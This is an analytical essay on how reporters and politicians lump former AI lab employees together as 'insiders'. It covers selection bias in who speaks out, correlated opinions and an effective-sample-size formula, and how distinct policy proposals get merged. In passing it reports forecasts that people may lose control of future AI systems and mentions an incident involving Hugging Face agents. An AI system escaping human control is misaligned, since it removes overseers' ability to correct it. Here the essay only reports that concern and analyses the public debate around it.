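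Rosenberg and colleagues also found that participants in both groups would learn a lot from hearing that their own peers had changed their minds. The researchers thought trust in peers' reasoning was a more likely explanation than a desire to conform. This finding may help explain why colleagues at a small organisation such as the AI Futures Project tend to revise their forecasts together.

### Who leaves and who speaks

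Former insiders who campaign in public are an unusual group. They chose to join a lab, leave it, and then speak out, and people with different opinions may have chosen differently at each step. Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, so he already cared about safety when he arrived.

Many people with similar fears stay at the labs. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition and said, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," Axios reported. His view is close to Coxon's, but he kept his job. Evan Hubinger, who also thinks AI could kill everyone, remains at Anthropic. Their opinions can't explain why Coxon resigned and they did not.

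Others leave and say nothing, and nobody knows what most of them think. Some may be content, while others may fear losing friends, future jobs or the value of their shares. OpenAI's old exit agreement put critics' equity at risk, so the company's early critics were people who could afford to lose that equity or were willing to risk it anyway.

Differences in who speaks publicly can badly distort the public's impression of what former employees think. Suppose 1,000 people leave the labs and 100 of them are alarmed about AI. If 30% of the alarmed speak publicly and 1% of the others do, the public hears from 30 alarmed people and 9 others. About three-quarters of those who speak are alarmed, compared with a tenth of those who left. If the alarmed were instead more likely to keep quiet, perhaps because they had signed stricter agreements, the public would underestimate how many there were.

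The explanations are also hard to separate with so few people to compare. Aschenbrenner did safety work, lost his job, fears China and runs an investment fund, and we can't isolate the effect of any one of these on his views. He says that working at a lab changed his mind about whether private companies should control AGI. That is better evidence of an effect than a comparison between him and someone else, but it is still his own account of his reasons.

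To find out how lab work affects people's opinions, researchers would have to survey recruits before they start and every year afterward, including after they leave, whether or not they speak in public. They would also need a comparison group, such as applicants who turned down an offer. Even then, outside events would affect both groups. A researcher who joined OpenAI in 2023 and by late 2026 had become frightened might have changed her mind because of what she saw at work, or because of public news such as the Hugging Face breach.

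## What can be claimed on behalf of former insiders

People who have left AI labs disagree about policy, though reporters and politicians often treat them as one group who all say that AI is dangerous and somebody should slow it down. That description fits Jacob Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo fairly well, but not Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants America to race, or Alex Turner, whose campaign concerns military contracts.

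### How different people become "insiders"

Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (12 February 2026) drew on five people, only two of whom had just left a lab. One was Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic and left partly to write poetry. His farewell letter warned that "the world is in peril", but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that he did not specify why he was leaving. The other was an OpenAI researcher whom Axios did not name, evidently Zoë Hitzig. She worried about advertising in ChatGPT, whose stored conversations she called "an archive of human candour that has no precedent", according to *Time To Resign?* in the newsletter AI for the rest of us.

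Hieu Pham, who wrote that he finally felt AI's "existential threat", still worked at OpenAI. Jason Calacanis is an investor who was remarking on how worried technologists had become. Matt Shumer is an entrepreneur whose post about AI's effect on jobs and daily life compared the moment to the eve of the pandemic and drew 56 million views in 36 hours. The five had more in common in mood than in policy. Hitzig's proposals on advertising, for example, would do nothing to slow AI down.

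Reporters were already merging insiders' separate concerns in 2024. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*, which covered a Senate hearing that September, attributed two concerns to "insiders", a fear of human-level AI and a worry that Washington was neglecting the harm AI already does. A law that addressed one might do little about the other.

Politicians go further when they add a policy to an insider's warning. Common Dreams reported that after Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said "the very people building this technology" admitted it could threaten humanity's future, and that he therefore wanted to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Coxon had suggested at most a temporary ban on improving models. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, whose warnings appeared in the same report, still worked at Anthropic, and the posts it quoted described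 a danger without proposing any law. Sanders may be right that such a danger justifies a ban, but he drew that conclusion himself.

An article's headline can also be stronger than the policies its author requests. Carson (2026) appeared under the headline *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down*, but his requests to Congress were milder. Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted labs to report incidents during internal testing, keep the logs, admit independent auditors and meet binding standards for risky internal tests, all of which a lab could do without slowing down.

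Conservative outlets also use the label "whistleblower". Berrien wrote in the Daily Wire, in *AI Insiders Reveal The Nightmare Scenario Keeping Them Up At Night*, that researchers were "publicly blowing the whistle" on their companies, though Coxon had revealed no company secrets. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, quotes Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, as saying that "whistleblowers are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI". But the public learned of the summer's best-known incident, the Hugging Face breach, from Hugging Face and OpenAI.

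The Associated Press described the three witnesses at Menin's hearing as "recently departed employees", but Kokotajlo had left OpenAI two and a half years earlier. When he told the council about the Hugging Face agents, he relied on information OpenAI had disclosed after he left, which any careful outsider could have used.

### Observations, forecasts and recommendations

Coxon's testimony at that hearing shows how a former insider's authority can weaken from one sentence to the next. Gioino reported Coxon's remark that people at the labs no longer check AI-written code "that carefully". This is an observation by someone who had been working there a month earlier. Another engineer could contradict it, and an auditor could check it against records of who reviewed which changes. However, Coxon knew only some teams at two companies, and "carefully" is his own judgment.

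His experience lends less support to his forecast that, on the current path, people will probably lose control of AI. He has seen how fast models improve, but the forecast also depends on whether researchers find better ways to control them and on what governments do in the meantime. Turner and Hubinger had similar access and give different figures, though for different events and periods. None of the three could have taken his figure directly from what he saw at work.

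Coxon recommends that the labs delay self-improving AI together. To judge this proposal, a lawmaker has to know whether competitors would keep to the deal, how China would respond, and how much delay to new medicines is worth accepting for a lower risk of catastrophe. A trade negotiator or an economist may know more than Coxon about the first two questions. The third is partly about values, and any voter has as much standing to answer it as Coxon does. He may be right, but his having worked at Anthropic is only a weak reason to think so.

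Newspapers put his forecast in their headlines, and members of Congress argued about remedies. His remark about the code got much less attention, although it was the claim he was best placed to make.

### How many independent voices there are

Ten people who reach the same conclusion separately are much stronger evidence than ten who reached it together. Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If *n* people estimate the same quantity equally well, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as reliable as that of this many independent people:

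*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten people's estimates count as ten independent ones if their mistakes are unrelated (*ρ* = 0), but only as one if they all make the same mistake (*ρ* = 1). At a correlation of 0.5, a figure invented for illustration, they are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent estimates. Adding more people at the same correlation barely raises that number. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, counted about 1,337 signatures on the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, and 1,337 estimates with that correlation would be worth just under two independent ones.

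Nobody can say what the true correlation is among the people treated here, but many of them have documented links:

- Six of the seven cases involve people who worked at OpenAI. Turner's is the exception. Before Coxon, most public criticism from departing researchers was aimed at OpenAI, as Fortune (2026) noted.
- Kokotajlo helped organise the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, so anyone who counts the letter and his later campaign as two voices counts him twice.
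- Coxon and Dario Amodei both signed the petition, at a time when Coxon worked for Amodei's company. Coxon also admires Kokotajlo's scenarios.
- Steven Adler and Dean Ball are both among Miles Brundage's co-authors on auditing, and Ball had earlier written an article with Kokotajlo.

Turner is harder to connect to the other six. In his online Future of Life Institute profile, *Alex Turner*, he wrote that he thought AI would "go very wrong by default". That places him in the wider group of researchers who worry about extinction, but doesn't show that he took his views from any of them.

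A few more links are financial. Brundage's institute accepts free use of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Aschenbrenner's fund has held a stake in Anthropic. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a political committee that backs AI safety, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. These links are reasons to look for conflicts of interest, but they are weaker evidence that anyone copied anyone else's opinion.

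Lists of warnings can count the same person more than once. Lichtenberg counted at least five notable safety-related exits or mass statements since 2023, starting with Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. The list includes both Coxon's resignation and the petition he had signed. Lichtenberg also described the "information cascade", in which people see that many others have endorsed a belief and follow them instead of relying on their own judgment. If an engineer signs a petition because admired colleagues have signed it, that signature is not additional evidence for the petition's claims.

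Having worked at the same lab weakens former employees' testimony about what they saw less than it weakens their forecasts. Two close friends can corroborate each other's account of a manager cutting a safety test short if each saw it happen, but not if both heard about it from the same colleague. Agreement also counts for more when it comes from people who usually disagree, which is why Kokotajlo's joint call with Ball for more disclosure was more persuasive than another statement from Kokotajlo's colleagues would have been.

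### People the phrase leaves out

Aschenbrenner is the best-known former lab employee who favours speed, though he wanted the government in charge. Yann LeCun, who has left Meta, has long argued against regulating AI research. He opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. If Meta counts as a frontier lab, LeCun is as much a former insider as Coxon, and the phrase "insiders warn" leaves out his view.

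Other people leave one lab to build AI somewhere else. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI, and two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, said he was going to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). David Silver had left DeepMind that January to found a start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, Fortune reported. These moves show that all three wanted to keep building AI, but they are little evidence of which laws the three would support, since Amodei runs a lab and also asks for regulation.

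Even some departures that reporters count as warnings led to more AI development. The News International listed Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, among those who had rung "this bell" before Coxon. Sutskever then co-founded another lab, Safe Superintelligence.

The available figures are too patchy to show what share of people who leave AI labs speak out. In an undated analysis of LinkedIn profiles, Sifted counted 16 former DeepMind employees who had launched ventures in twelve months, up from seven the year before. Kokotajlo's account implies that about 14 of some 30 people working on AGI safety had left OpenAI by August 2024. Only five former OpenAI employees signed the letter by name that June, and some of them may have worked on other teams. In the week that Sharma and Hitzig resigned, Axios' *AI+* (2026) opened by remarking on how hard it was to keep up with departures from xAI,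 and CNN's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* (2026) noted that Silicon Valley is known for high turnover.

Current staff do not all agree either. The February article about the alarm also reported that most people at the labs remained "bullish" about steering the technology safely. Some were clearly worried by July, when nearly 10% of Anthropic's workforce signed the petition. The rest may have disagreed with it, thought signing unwise, or not got round to signing.

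### What former insiders gain and lose as a group

A group can protect its more exposed members. The OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter anonymously could rely on named former colleagues to speak to reporters. Forlini criticised Coxon for giving so little detail but thought his vagueness might make it easier for others to speak up without having to prove their claims. Menin encouraged current and former employees to come forward, confidentially if they preferred.

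Politicians also take insiders more seriously when more than one of them speaks out. The News International argued that Congress took notice of Coxon, after ignoring earlier leavers, because Hubinger backed him within hours. Other factors probably mattered too, but a researcher is harder to dismiss as disgruntled when a former colleague agrees with him. The attention has lasted. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) says that senior Democrats demanded new restrictions in late November, after Axios reported on safety alarms inside the labs.

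A joint message accurately represents former insiders' views on some questions. For example, Coxon, Kokotajlo, Turner, Brundage and the signatories of the 2024 letter all want people outside the labs to have more information about what happens inside them.

Speaking as a group makes each former insider answerable for the others' claims. If 2027 ends without a loss of control, opponents would call Coxon's warning about that year a failed prediction, and if he had been speaking for "the insiders", it would count against Turner too. Yet much of Turner's case involves no forecast. In a short version of his resignation essay, he points out that Demis Hassabis says "nothing's changed about our principles", although Hassabis co-wrote the post that removed the weapons ban from Google's AI principles. Anyone can compare the two statements, whatever happens in 2027.

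Executives make the group more impressive and easier to attack. When Anthropic and OpenAI warned about their own technology, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what they had to gain. That is a fair question to ask of companies about to sell shares, but it is much less damaging to a researcher who gave up his shares.

Lawmakers can pick the former insider who suits them. A senator who wants a pause in AI development can quote Coxon, while a colleague who wants a Manhattan Project for AI can quote Aschenbrenner, and both can truthfully say that someone from OpenAI supports them. To judge that claim, voters need to know who the person is and whether the senator is relying on what the person saw or only on what the person believes.

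### Rewriting one sentence

Take a typical sentence: "Former AI insiders warn that the technology will escape human control and want governments to pause it."

"Former AI insiders" includes LeCun, Aschenbrenner and everyone who left quietly, so names would be more accurate. "Will escape" is too strong even for Coxon, who said "more likely than not" and only "on the current path". He was also describing a danger from future systems, which "the technology" obscures. The claim that they "want governments to pause it" is roughly true of Kokotajlo, if an agreed slowdown counts as a pause. Coxon would start with the labs themselves, and Turner's proposal would not slow AI development.

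An accurate version, limited to the New York hearing, would be about three times as long: "Three former AI researchers told New York's city council in October 2026 that people could lose control of future AI systems. Jacob Coxon wants the labs to delay AI that improves itself, Daniel Kokotajlo wants a slowdown agreed with China, and Alex Turner is campaigning for limits on military use." An editor with room for one line could print "Three former AI researchers fear loss of control but propose different remedies".
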